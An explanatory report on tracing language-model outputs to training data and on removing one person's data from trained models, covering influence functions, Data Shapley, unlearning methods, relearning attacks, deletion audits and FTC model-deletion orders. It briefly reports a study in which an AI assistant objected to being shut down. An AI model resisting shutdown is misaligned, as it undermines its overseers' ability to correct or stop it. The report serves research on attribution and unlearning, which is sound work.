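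The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to compute, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for 52 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, nevertheless applied influence functions to a model of that size. They treated the layers as independent, used the parameters of only one type of layer, searched a fraction of the training data and left out fine-tuning. They acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. The scores are closer to an estimate of how the finished model would change if a page counted for more or less in training, while the model had to stay near its present parameters and predictions.

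Their results still help show where outputs come from. In one test, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man near death in a desert. Influence was usually spread over many passages. It also depended on word order. A passage had much influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A page with the sentence "our pharmacist is Mara Lind" might therefore contribute little when someone asks what Mara Lind does.

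### How well the estimates predict retraining

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, learned the effects of training data from a very large number of training runs. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures, and then fitted a weight to every picture so that

predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the pictures included

The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of real training. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures, chosen using the weights, was enough to make the classifiers mislabel the test picture. But nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times, and the weights describe how models trained this way behave on average, not how one particular model does.

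A faster method, TRAK, needs only a handful of trained models. It replaces the network with a simpler model, for which a formula gives the leave-one-out effect, and randomly compresses the gradients to make them manageable (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023, *TRAK*). On small image and language classifiers, TRAK could match datamodels in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these shortcuts mathematically. The simplification causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, whereas too much compression can make even these hard to tell apart.

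Park and colleagues also introduced a common test for such methods, in which a researcher trains models on random subsets of the data and checks how well a method predicts the order of the results. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found that existing methods scored 0.25 on an image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma 2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97 when they left out a random 1% of the examples.

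MAGIC works backwards through the training run, one update at a time, and calculates exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have affected the final model. It therefore applies to one specific model, provided everything else about the run stays fixed, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. Its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because it estimates the effect of large changes by extending the slope for tiny ones.

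For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. It scores every training example at once, which is useful to a researcher who doesn't know which of a million examples mattered. Someone who only wants to know what Mara's data did would do better to retrain the model once without it, and could then test as many outputs as they like. Ilyas and Engstrom also removed examples at random rather than removing everything about one person, and their language experiments covered only fine-tuning, which uses far less data than the original training.

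### When two people supply the same fact

Even an exact leave-one-out score can be a poor measure of contribution. Suppose a training set comes from three people, where A and B each supply the same fact and C supplies nothing relevant. The result has a value of 1 if the model learns the fact and 0 if it doesn't, and either A's text or B's is enough to teach it. If A's text is removed, the model still learns the fact from B's, so A's score is zero. B's score is zero for the same reason. C's score is also zero, so the measure gives A and B no more credit than someone who supplied nothing relevant, even though the model learned the fact from their text.

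Data Shapley gives a more sensible answer. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each one adds on arrival:

share of a person = average over all orders of (value just after they join − value just before)

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
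| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A and B each get half, C gets nothing, and the shares add up to the full value. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is the only formula that has these properties, treats equal contributors equally and allows scores from different tasks to be added together.

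A contributed half of the value, but if she leaves, the only change is that B's share rises to 1. How much a person contributed is therefore a different question from what would change if she left. A claim for payment depends on her contribution, whereas a request for erasure depends on the effect of her leaving, so A could reasonably ask to be paid for a fact that the model would retain without her.

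Adding up individual scores can also understate a group's influence. In the example, A's and B's leave-one-out scores sum to zero, but removing both people takes the value from 1 to 0. Park and colleagues note that the vast majority of attribution methods score a group by summing its members' scores. If forty pages give Mara's job title, each page may score close to zero, and so may their sum, even if removing all forty would stop the model from producing the title.

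Shapley shares depend on how one counts the contributors. If two people post the same fact and one of them posts it from two accounts, three sources split the credit and that person gets two thirds of it. Credit goes to whoever supplied the information, regardless of whom it is about. If forty websites publish Mara's job title, each gets a fortieth, and Mara gets nothing unless one of the sites is hers.

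The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with every contributor and exceeds a billion at thirty. According to *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), the original version of Data Shapley sampled random orders of the data and stopped adding examples once more of them made little difference. It still had to train a model many times.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing the credit during a single training run. They treat each update as a separate game among the passages in its batch. Since one update changes the parameters only slightly, a passage's share of it is roughly

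contribution ≈ step size × (gradient of the passage · gradient of a test passage)

The dot denotes a measure of how much the two gradients point the same way. The passage's total is the sum of its contributions from every update. A more exact version also reduces the credit for passages that resemble others in the batch. The simple version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and the more exact one takes about twice as long.

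The developer has to choose the test passages before training starts, so they can't trace an unexpected output later unless they saved intermediate versions of the model. Wang and colleagues tried the method only on the smallest GPT-2 model. The method also might not split the credit equally between A and B. If their pages fall into different batches, the model may learn the fact from whichever page comes first and have little left to learn from the other.

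### Matching the words

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the output. The OLMoTrace system does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, and shows as many as ten documents containing each one. The data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, but an index lists every position in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so a search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

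Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat these documents as the cause of the output. A response that contains "works as a pharmacist" will match pages about many pharmacists, and the model might have produced the phrase without any one of them. Matching can also miss the real source if the model rewords it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first for longer passages after researchers renamed the variables in the code.

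For Mara's phone number, a match is much better evidence. A model is very unlikely to produce her ten digits by chance, so if they occur on only three pages in the training data, at least one of those pages is almost certainly the source. (The same search tool could help a stranger find her number in the data, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.)

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared text search with influence functions, using a model with 8 billion parameters that they trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in, they searched all 365 million training passages with both methods. The text search used BM25, a standard formula that looks for shared words. The other method was TrackStar, their own refinement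 of influence functions, which needed 87 terabytes for compressed gradients alone.

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, placing one among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much more likely it became to give the right answer. The probability rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's. In a similar test on sentences from Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar selected.

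One of the facts was that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The model got this right, but the passage that most influenced its answer was about a different person, a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed that he died in its capital. A correct statement about one person can depend on data about someone else, who would have no reason to suspect this.

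The extra training step doesn't show what the model would have known without a passage. If the model had already learned a fact thoroughly from one page, training on that page again would teach it little, and the page would seem unimportant. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the model's output also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, so it may be smaller in current systems.

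Attribution may help more with false statements. Chang and colleagues looked at 1,592 questions the model answered wrongly and found influential passages supporting the wrong answer in 28.5% of cases. Many of these answers were arguably right, such as calling the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question, which suggests guesswork. If a chatbot falsely accuses Mara of theft, attribution might lead to a page about another Mara or to no identifiable source.

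### Facts and procedures

Some outputs depend on particular documents much more than other outputs do. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on two Cohere models' answers to factual and simple mathematical questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

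The models seemed to solve mathematical problems by drawing on procedures instead of looking up the answers. If a document strongly influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line, it usually also influenced the answers to slope questions with different numbers. Many of the most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in code. On average, each document had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

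Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare but highly influential documents. They argue that this is unlikely to explain the results, because the sample contained answers to many of the calculations and these ranked low. Their tests covered only simple mathematics, but the ability to guess Mara's income from her writing is probably more like a procedure than a fact. If so, its sources would be scattered across so many people's texts that tracing it to any one person would mean little.

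### Attribution as a basis for payment

Wang and colleagues argue that some owners of training data deserve royalties even when an output doesn't resemble their work. They took a Wikipedia passage about a musician and had another model write new texts on similar topics, such as a story about a violinist who discovers jazz. Among about 320,000 training passages, the Wikipedia passage ranked 142nd on average by its contribution to these texts. BM25, a method that compares words, ranked it around 20,900th.

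This is good evidence that influence extends beyond copying, but a high rank doesn't show how large a share the passage deserves. It also doesn't establish a right to payment, since copyright doesn't protect a topic. The sums could be tiny. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among 3.2 billion documents, the payment would be about 31 cents per document. Wang and colleagues also found that around 16% of the passages they scored had a negative value, which means the passages made the model worse at predicting the test text. Anyone designing a payment scheme would have to decide whether those passages' authors get nothing or owe money.

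Paying people according to these scores magnifies any errors in them. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), which studies AI-generated music, found that two methods can rank creators similarly yet give them scores that differ by orders of magnitude. It concludes that current scores are so noisy that nearly all creators are better off with a fixed licence fee than with royalties. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) notes that Shapley values and influence functions both depend on the chosen measure of performance. A novelist might earn more if the model is judged on storytelling than on answering medical questions.

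Developers would also have a reason to influence the scores. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (Keating, Torp and Smith, 2026) shows that an AI company can keep the benefit of authors' works while shifting the credit, and so the payments, to copyright-free data of its choosing. It can do this without altering the authors' data or breaking the proposed rules. Under the Shapley formula, for example, a developer could add eight free sources that state the same fact as A and B. The shares of A and B would then each fall from a half to a tenth, although their texts are as useful as before.

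A fixed fee avoids most of these problems because it pays for permission to use a text, whatever the text contributes. It would not help Mara much, though, because the fee for the forty pages that mention her job title would go to the people who published them.

### Attribution as evidence

Someone bringing a legal claim would have to prove several things separately. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns against treating evidence that a dataset included a work as evidence that a model reproduced it or that the developer lacked permission. Likewise, proof that Mara's page was in the training data doesn't show that it affected a particular answer.

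Her claim would be strongest for the phone number, and a text search would usually be enough to support it. Attribution scores would matter more for her job title, which the model could have learned from many pages or guessed, but they are also least reliable there.

*Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of influence functions on language models didn't explicitly verify that high-scoring examples had the properties relevant to the output. Other methods are sensitive to wording. In one test by *DataDignity* (2026), a system trained to find the source of a small model's answers ranked the right document in its top ten for 78% of plain queries, but for 24% when synonyms replaced some of the words.

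A rights claim would also need a score for a person rather than a passage, and little research seems to group scores that way. The method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) can score training data in units of any size. In principle, a unit could include everything about one person, but someone would first have to find all of it. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from models that make predictions from tables of data. Grouping training examples by the process that generated them made the rankings slightly more stable across repeated analyses, from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions. But different methods could each give stable results and still disagree about which data mattered, so each side in a court case could pick the method that favoured it.

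All of these methods require access that an outsider rarely has:

| What someone wants to know | Method | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the output repeats training text | OLMoTrace | The full training data, but not the parameters |
| Which passages influenced the output | Influence functions or TRAK | The parameters and the training data, to compute a gradient for each passage |
| What this model would have done without her data | MAGIC, or retraining without her | The data in its original order, the starting parameters, the training settings and a great deal of computing |
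| What share of the model's performance is hers | Data Shapley in one run | Access during training, with test passages chosen in advance |

Better software makes gradients faster to compute. *dattri-LLM* (2026), for instance, is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier tools. But such software doesn't help a claimant who has no data to run it on. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that, in a copyright case thirteen authors brought against Meta, the company had described the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model as "intentionally withheld for competitive reasons". The court did order Meta to hand over some of the datasets used after the main training.

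*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes a way around this problem for copyright cases. A claimant would first make a basic case from the model's outputs and any evidence that the developer had access to the work. The developer would then have to disclose how it trained the model and provide an initial analysis, which the claimant could challenge. This would also suit data protection law, which already requires a developer to show that it complies. Mara could show that a chatbot gives her job title. The developer, which has the data and the computers, would then have to work out whether the model would still give it if it had been trained without her pages.

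## Can one person's data be removed from a trained model?

A developer can delete the three web pages with Mara's phone number from its files in minutes. Removing their effect from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, is much harder because training merged it with the effects of billions of other pages in the same parameters. The methods range from training a new model to adding a filter, and those that need less computation generally offer weaker guarantees.

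### Retraining from scratch

The most reliable method is to take Mara's pages out of the training data, discard the model and train a new one on the rest. The new model's parameters can't contain anything from pages that weren't used to train it. Since two runs on the same data give different parameters, there is no single correct model to compare the result with. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore define a record as unlearned if training on it and then deleting it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without it.

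The obstacle to retraining a model without a person's data is the computing time required. Chu and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that retraining a language model takes 900 to 1,800 days on one A100 graphics processor, and the largest models need far more. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that many thousands of people might ask for deletion. A developer could handle their requests in batches, or leave their data out of the next model it already planned to train, but the old model would stay in use in the meantime.

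Even a retrained model may produce what the developer removed from its training data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Bogen and colleagues found that it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the data includes people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, a retrained model may still produce Mara's job title if the developer misses some of the forty pages.

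### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues developed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) that reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. Each record affects only one model, so deleting it means retraining about a twentieth of the system. To save more time, the developer can add each shard's data in slices and save the parameters before each new slice. After a deletion, training restarts from the version saved just before the slice containing the deleted record was added.

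This is exact unlearning, and on simple tasks it works well. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting 8 records from a set of shopping data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and deleting 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. (Starting from models already trained on other data cut that loss to about two points.)

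The saving shrinks as deletions reach more shards. If *k* pages fall into 20 shards at random,

expected number of shards to retrain = 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

The three pages with Mara's phone number would be spread across about 3 shards. The forty with her job title would be spread across about 17, so a single person's request would require retraining most of the system. The developer could put everything about her into one shard, but would have to find it all before training, and a page about several people can't go into a separate shard for each of them.

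SISA is a poor fit for large language models for other reasons too. Each of the 20 models would learn from a twentieth of the text, so most of them would lack any given rare fact. A vote works for labels such as "cat" or "dog", but to write text the system would have to run all 20 models and combine their probabilities for every token. The developer also has to choose SISA before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3.

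*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds only if people's deletion requests don't depend on what the models have produced. But Mara might well ask for deletion because a chatbot printed her number. The paper restores a guarantee for such cases by choosing the records for each shard independently of the other shards, so a record can be in several shards or none.

### Certified removal

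In 2019 Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed accepting a small difference from retraining, provided that the developer can prove a limit on it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, give the general form of the definition, which applies the inequality of differential privacy to the unlearned and the retrained model. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

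and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

Guo's method makes one correction to the finished parameters:

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹ × g(deleted record)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the record, and H is the Hessian from influence functions, computed on the remaining data. The correction brings the model's parameters close to those that retraining would have produced, and random noise added during the original training hides the small error that remains. The proof assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has come close to it, as it can for simple linear classifiers. Errors also add up over many deletions, so the developer must eventually retrain.

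Language models don't meet these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues describe certified methods for neural networks in general, which continue training on the remaining data while adding noise. But Bogen and colleagues report that nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for classifiers and don't carry over directly to models that generate text.

A model trained with differential privacy at an ε of 2 already satisfies the inequality for any single record, so the developer could leave the model unchanged after a deletion request. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach because the model would still contain a small contribution from the record, which deletion should remove completely.

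### Changing the parameters without a guarantee

Most methods for language models offer no proof. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the text to be forgotten:

new parameters = old parameters + (step size × gradient of the loss on that text)

Each step makes Mara's number less likely. But the loss, −ln(probability), has no upper limit, so the steps keep changing the model after the number has become very unlikely and begin to damage its other abilities. Developers usually add a second term that keeps the loss low on text the model should retain.

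Chu and colleagues limited the damage to the model by applying gradient ascent only to the sensitive strings in a passage of code, such as passwords and email addresses, and protecting the surrounding code. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced memorisation of the targeted data by 93.89% and preserved 99% of the model's performance. The process took about 47 seconds per sample.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the pushing itself. It adapts a method for training models to prefer some responses to others, and treats the text to be forgotten as a response to avoid. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its original probability. In the simplest setting, NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by

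weight = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

The weight that negative preference optimization (NPO) gives a text starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as likely as before, so training pushes its probability down less and less strongly. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, reports that NPO makes a model forget more than gradient ascent does for the same damage to the model.

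Other methods change a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while other text produces the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information about the subject. A more selective method, PISCES, looks for directions in the parameters that correspond to a concept and edits only those. Xu and colleagues point out that PISCES depends on finding all of these directions, and that it doesn't edit the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another.

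Developers can also replace a single fact in a model with another, as in the experiment that changed the American president from Trump to Macron. This is awkward for personal data because a model edited to replace "pharmacist" with "teacher" will produce a false statement about Mara, who could then demand a correction.

### Output suppression

Output suppression leaves the parameters unchanged. A filter might block any response that contains Mara's phone number, or the model might have a standing instruction not to discuss her. Suppression takes effect immediately and can also block guesses and invented claims, which removing her pages might not prevent.

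However, the filter generally needs a copy of the number to recognise it, so the developer has to store what Mara wanted deleted. A filter that looks for the exact digits will miss the number written out in words, and one that blocks her name will also block output about everyone else called Mara Lind. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

| Method | Cost | What it guarantees |
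|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A full training run | The deleted pages have no effect |
| SISA with 20 shards | About a twentieth of a run for one page, but most of a run for forty | The same, if requests don't depend on the models' outputs |
| Certified removal | Low for linear classifiers, higher for neural networks | A limit on the difference from retraining, if the assumptions hold |
| Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and editing | Usually a tiny fraction of a run | Nothing |
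| Output suppression | A check on each response | Nothing about the parameters |

### What the benchmarks test

Researchers usually judge approximate methods by questioning the model afterwards. One of the best-known tests, TOFU, uses invented authors. A researcher fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about them, tries to remove some of the authors, and compares the result with a model that never trained on those authors. One of its measures is

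truth ratio = average probability of wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

If the model still retains information about an author, it gives the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, and the ratio is low. The method passes if the ratios are similar to those of the comparison model. Another test, MUSE, uses books and news articles, and checks for leaks of private information as well as recall of the text.

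The ranking of unlearning methods can reverse depending on the measure used. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison called OpenUnlearning, which ran many methods on TOFU under the same conditions. Gradient ascent with a retention term suppressed the targets strongly but scored poorly on privacy, because the model no longer behaved like one that had never trained on them. The method ranked higher when the comparison left out privacy. The privacy score matters for Mara because a model that had never processed her pages would assign her number about the same probability as any other. If the model assigns it a far lower probability than other numbers, somebody has evidently tried to remove it.

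Newer benchmarks cover some of what TOFU and MUSE leave out. DUSK uses documents that share information, so a method must remove what appears in only one of them. DUAL compares facts learned in the original training with facts added by fine-tuning, and PCH uses a stream of requests instead of one. Another test, Leak@k, samples many answers to the same question, because a model that gives a harmless answer once may give the removed answer on a later try. Xu and colleagues conclude that studies often test whether the target information is gone and whether the model still works, but seldom check later whether the information has come back.

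### Removed knowledge often returns

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard than a model's answers. Suppose a developer wants to remove the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. If the removal worked, the parameters should be no different from what they would have been had the right answer been 1949 instead of 1948. In the notation of information theory,

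I(parameters after unlearning; right answer) = 0

To estimate how much a model retains after an attempt to remove information, researchers tried to remove a set of facts, unrelated to one another, from Llama 3 8B. They then trained the model further on some of those facts and tested it on the others. Because the facts were unrelated, the extra training could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions. If it answered correctly more often than guessing would allow, it must have retained some of the tested facts.

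For facts from the model's original training, at least 88% of the accuracy came back. This was true of gradient ascent with a retention term, of RMU, and of training on wrong answers, whenever the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the information had been hidden all along. (The percentage compares the unlearned model with the original after the same further training.)

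The results were different for birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Most of the accuracy returned for RMU, but less than 35% returned for the other two methods. Guessing among four possible answers would give at least 25%, so those two methods had mostly removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that TOFU, which also adds invented people by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look easier than it would be for Mara, whose data was in the original training set.

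Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions, and later training on related text reverses the change because it mainly acts along the same ones. Their method, MCU, concentrates the unlearning on the minor directions. The table shows their results with Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about hacking, where guessing would score 25% and the original model scored 57.6%.

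| Method | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| An older robust method (MLP Breaking with CIR) | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same method with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last combination is a large improvement and barely affected the model's general knowledge. But MCU contributed little to RMU on its own, so much of the gain comes from the method it was added to.

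Other recent methods do well on the usual tests, but their forgetting weakens when the model trains on the deleted data again. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score for forgetting and answer quality of 0.97 on TOFU's smallest deletion task, compared with 0.64 for NPO, but also reports that its method suffers under this further training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports more resistance to it than gradient ascent or NPO, but less than retraining. Both tests are harder to interpret than Deeb and Roger's, because training on the deleted data can teach a model the facts again even if they had been removed.

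In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the one that had seen Korean before learned it much faster. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still retains what it was supposed to forget.

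A third model, which started from random parameters and learned from the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English one. So a developer can first suppress something in a model and then train a fresh model on its outputs, a procedure known as distillation, which many developers already use to make smaller models. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

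starting parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × scaled random noise

A larger α removes more, but the model then takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining with 60% to 80% of the computing. It also has an advantage over retraining when nobody can find all the relevant data, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the data. But Korean is a broad ability, and it remains to be shown that the method can remove one person's details from a large model with much less computing than retraining.

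Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that further training, even on unrelated tasks, can undo unlearning and bring back the removed knowledge. This is a risk even for a chatbot that only its developer can train, because developers often train their models further. The risk is greater for models with published parameters, which anyone can train.

### Proving that a deletion took place

If the developer tells Mara that it has removed her data, she can't easily check. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even full access to the parameters would not let her verify the removal. Each training update uses the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average, so different data can produce the same parameters. A developer might leave its model unchanged and claim to have unlearned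 Mara's pages by pointing to a training set without them that could have produced the same model.

They compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back, the builder could give her an unused one from the other friend and leave the castle alone. No one could tell from looking at the castle whose brick was in it.

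Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the process, not of the resulting parameters. A developer would have to use a suitable procedure and give an auditor evidence that it did so, such as a log of the batches and intermediate parameters. The auditor could then repeat individual steps and check that they produce the recorded results.

A log might be forged too. Different computers give slightly different results, so the auditor has to tolerate small errors, and the researchers reported finding substitute batches that stayed within that tolerance. Later work disputes how serious this is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors from existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary ones, so an auditor would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions,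 the chance of finding a suitable substitute at random is extremely small, although someone could still construct one deliberately.

These findings make a log better evidence, but they don't help an auditor who has only the finished parameters and no steps to repeat. Developers may also be unwilling to show an auditor their training data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on comparison with retraining are generally impossible to audit, and instead proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs still depend on the removed information.

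### Deciding what to forget

An audit can confirm that a developer left out the listed pages, but not that the list was complete. Pages about Mara may call her Mara Lind, M. Lind, a former surname, a username or "the pharmacist on Station Road", and some pages that name Mara Lind may be about someone else. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for photographs, where a request might cover only portraits of the person, family pictures as well, or every picture in which she appears, even in the background. A broader request leaves less of her data in but removes more of other people's.

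*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to remove everything a model associates with a named subject. The method finds the pattern of activations that distinguishes questions about the subject from others, suppresses it, and trains a small set of extra parameters to reproduce the effect. On the TOFU benchmark, it scored 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting.

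The researchers then tested Llama 3.1 8B on real subjects from Wikipedia and Wikidata with harder questions that used aliases, descriptions, relationships and other languages. Before removal, the model revealed information about the subject in response to 63.89% of these questions. After removal with the researchers' method, it did so for 20.15%, compared with 54% to 75% for the other methods. The researchers describe this as weakening the model's associations and don't claim that the deletion is irreversible.

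A model can also stop naming a person while retaining associations with them. After the same treatment, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters named the subject in only 3.3% of its answers. But words associated with the subject were on average 11 times as probable as before in the first ten tokens of those answers. The removal would have passed a test that counted only names. A test such as WikiMem, which measures what a model associates with a name, could help a developer decide what to remove, but it would miss associations with names that nobody tested.

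Removal can also delete too much. Erasing Mara's address shouldn't erase what the model learned about her street. Deleting some people's data can also make other people's easier to extract. The model may output false details in place of the deleted ones, so developers need to check what it outputs about Mara afterwards.

In a system with a memory, the list of what to delete has to include copies and summaries. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers placed marked strings in chat histories and then deleted the original entries. In the worst case, 20% or 22% of the strings could still be recovered, depending on the model, because summaries of the chats had preserved them. Deleting the summaries too brought the figure to zero. In another experiment, on medical questions, a combined method removed the target entries from a system's memory so that searches no longer found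 them, but the system still answered 73% of the questions correctly.

### How much to expect of unlearning

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. They count gradient ascent and RMU, along with filters, as forms of suppression because these methods make an output less likely but don't guarantee that the training data has no effect. They also argue that even after successful removal, a model could still guess things about a person, such as their health, from facts that a user supplies.

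The evidence that removed knowledge returns supports their first point, at least for the older methods. Lee and colleagues give the best answer to it so far, since distillation removed abilities about as thoroughly as retraining did. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not require complete removal if a developer can make information hard enough to reach. They add that this is difficult to verify, because an untried prompt may still retrieve the information.

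The point about guesses is correct, but it is an objection to unlearning only if people expect unlearning to prevent those guesses. Since a model can make them without Mara's data, blocking the output would help her more.

Unlearning is most likely to work on data like her phone number. The number is a short string that appears on only three pages, nothing else the model does depends on it, and a developer can compare the probability the model gives it with the probability it gives other numbers, before and after unlearning. The developer would still have to repeat the comparison each time it trained the model further.

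## What have authorities required of models trained on people's data?

No known method reliably removes one person's data from a large model short of retraining it, so the surest remedy an authority can order is deleting the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered this several times. European data protection authorities have the same power, but in their dispute with OpenAI they imposed a temporary ban and a fine.

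### Orders to delete models

The FTC's first such order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook users who took a personality quiz were told that it would not collect their names, but it collected identifying data about them and their friends. The firm used the data to train an algorithm that predicted people's personality traits. In 2019 the FTC ordered the firm to delete the data and any work product derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The firm had already filed for bankruptcy, so the order probably changed little. But the FTC later used similar wording against companies that were still in business.

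| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It ran face recognition on most users' photos by default, trained its own software on some of them, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts | The photos, the face data taken without consent, and models "developed in whole or in part" with users' photos |
| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent | The data, and any models or algorithms built with it |
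| Rite Aid (2023) | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |

The orders take away what a company gained by breaking the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A fine alone would have let the company keep the software, which may have been worth more than the fine.

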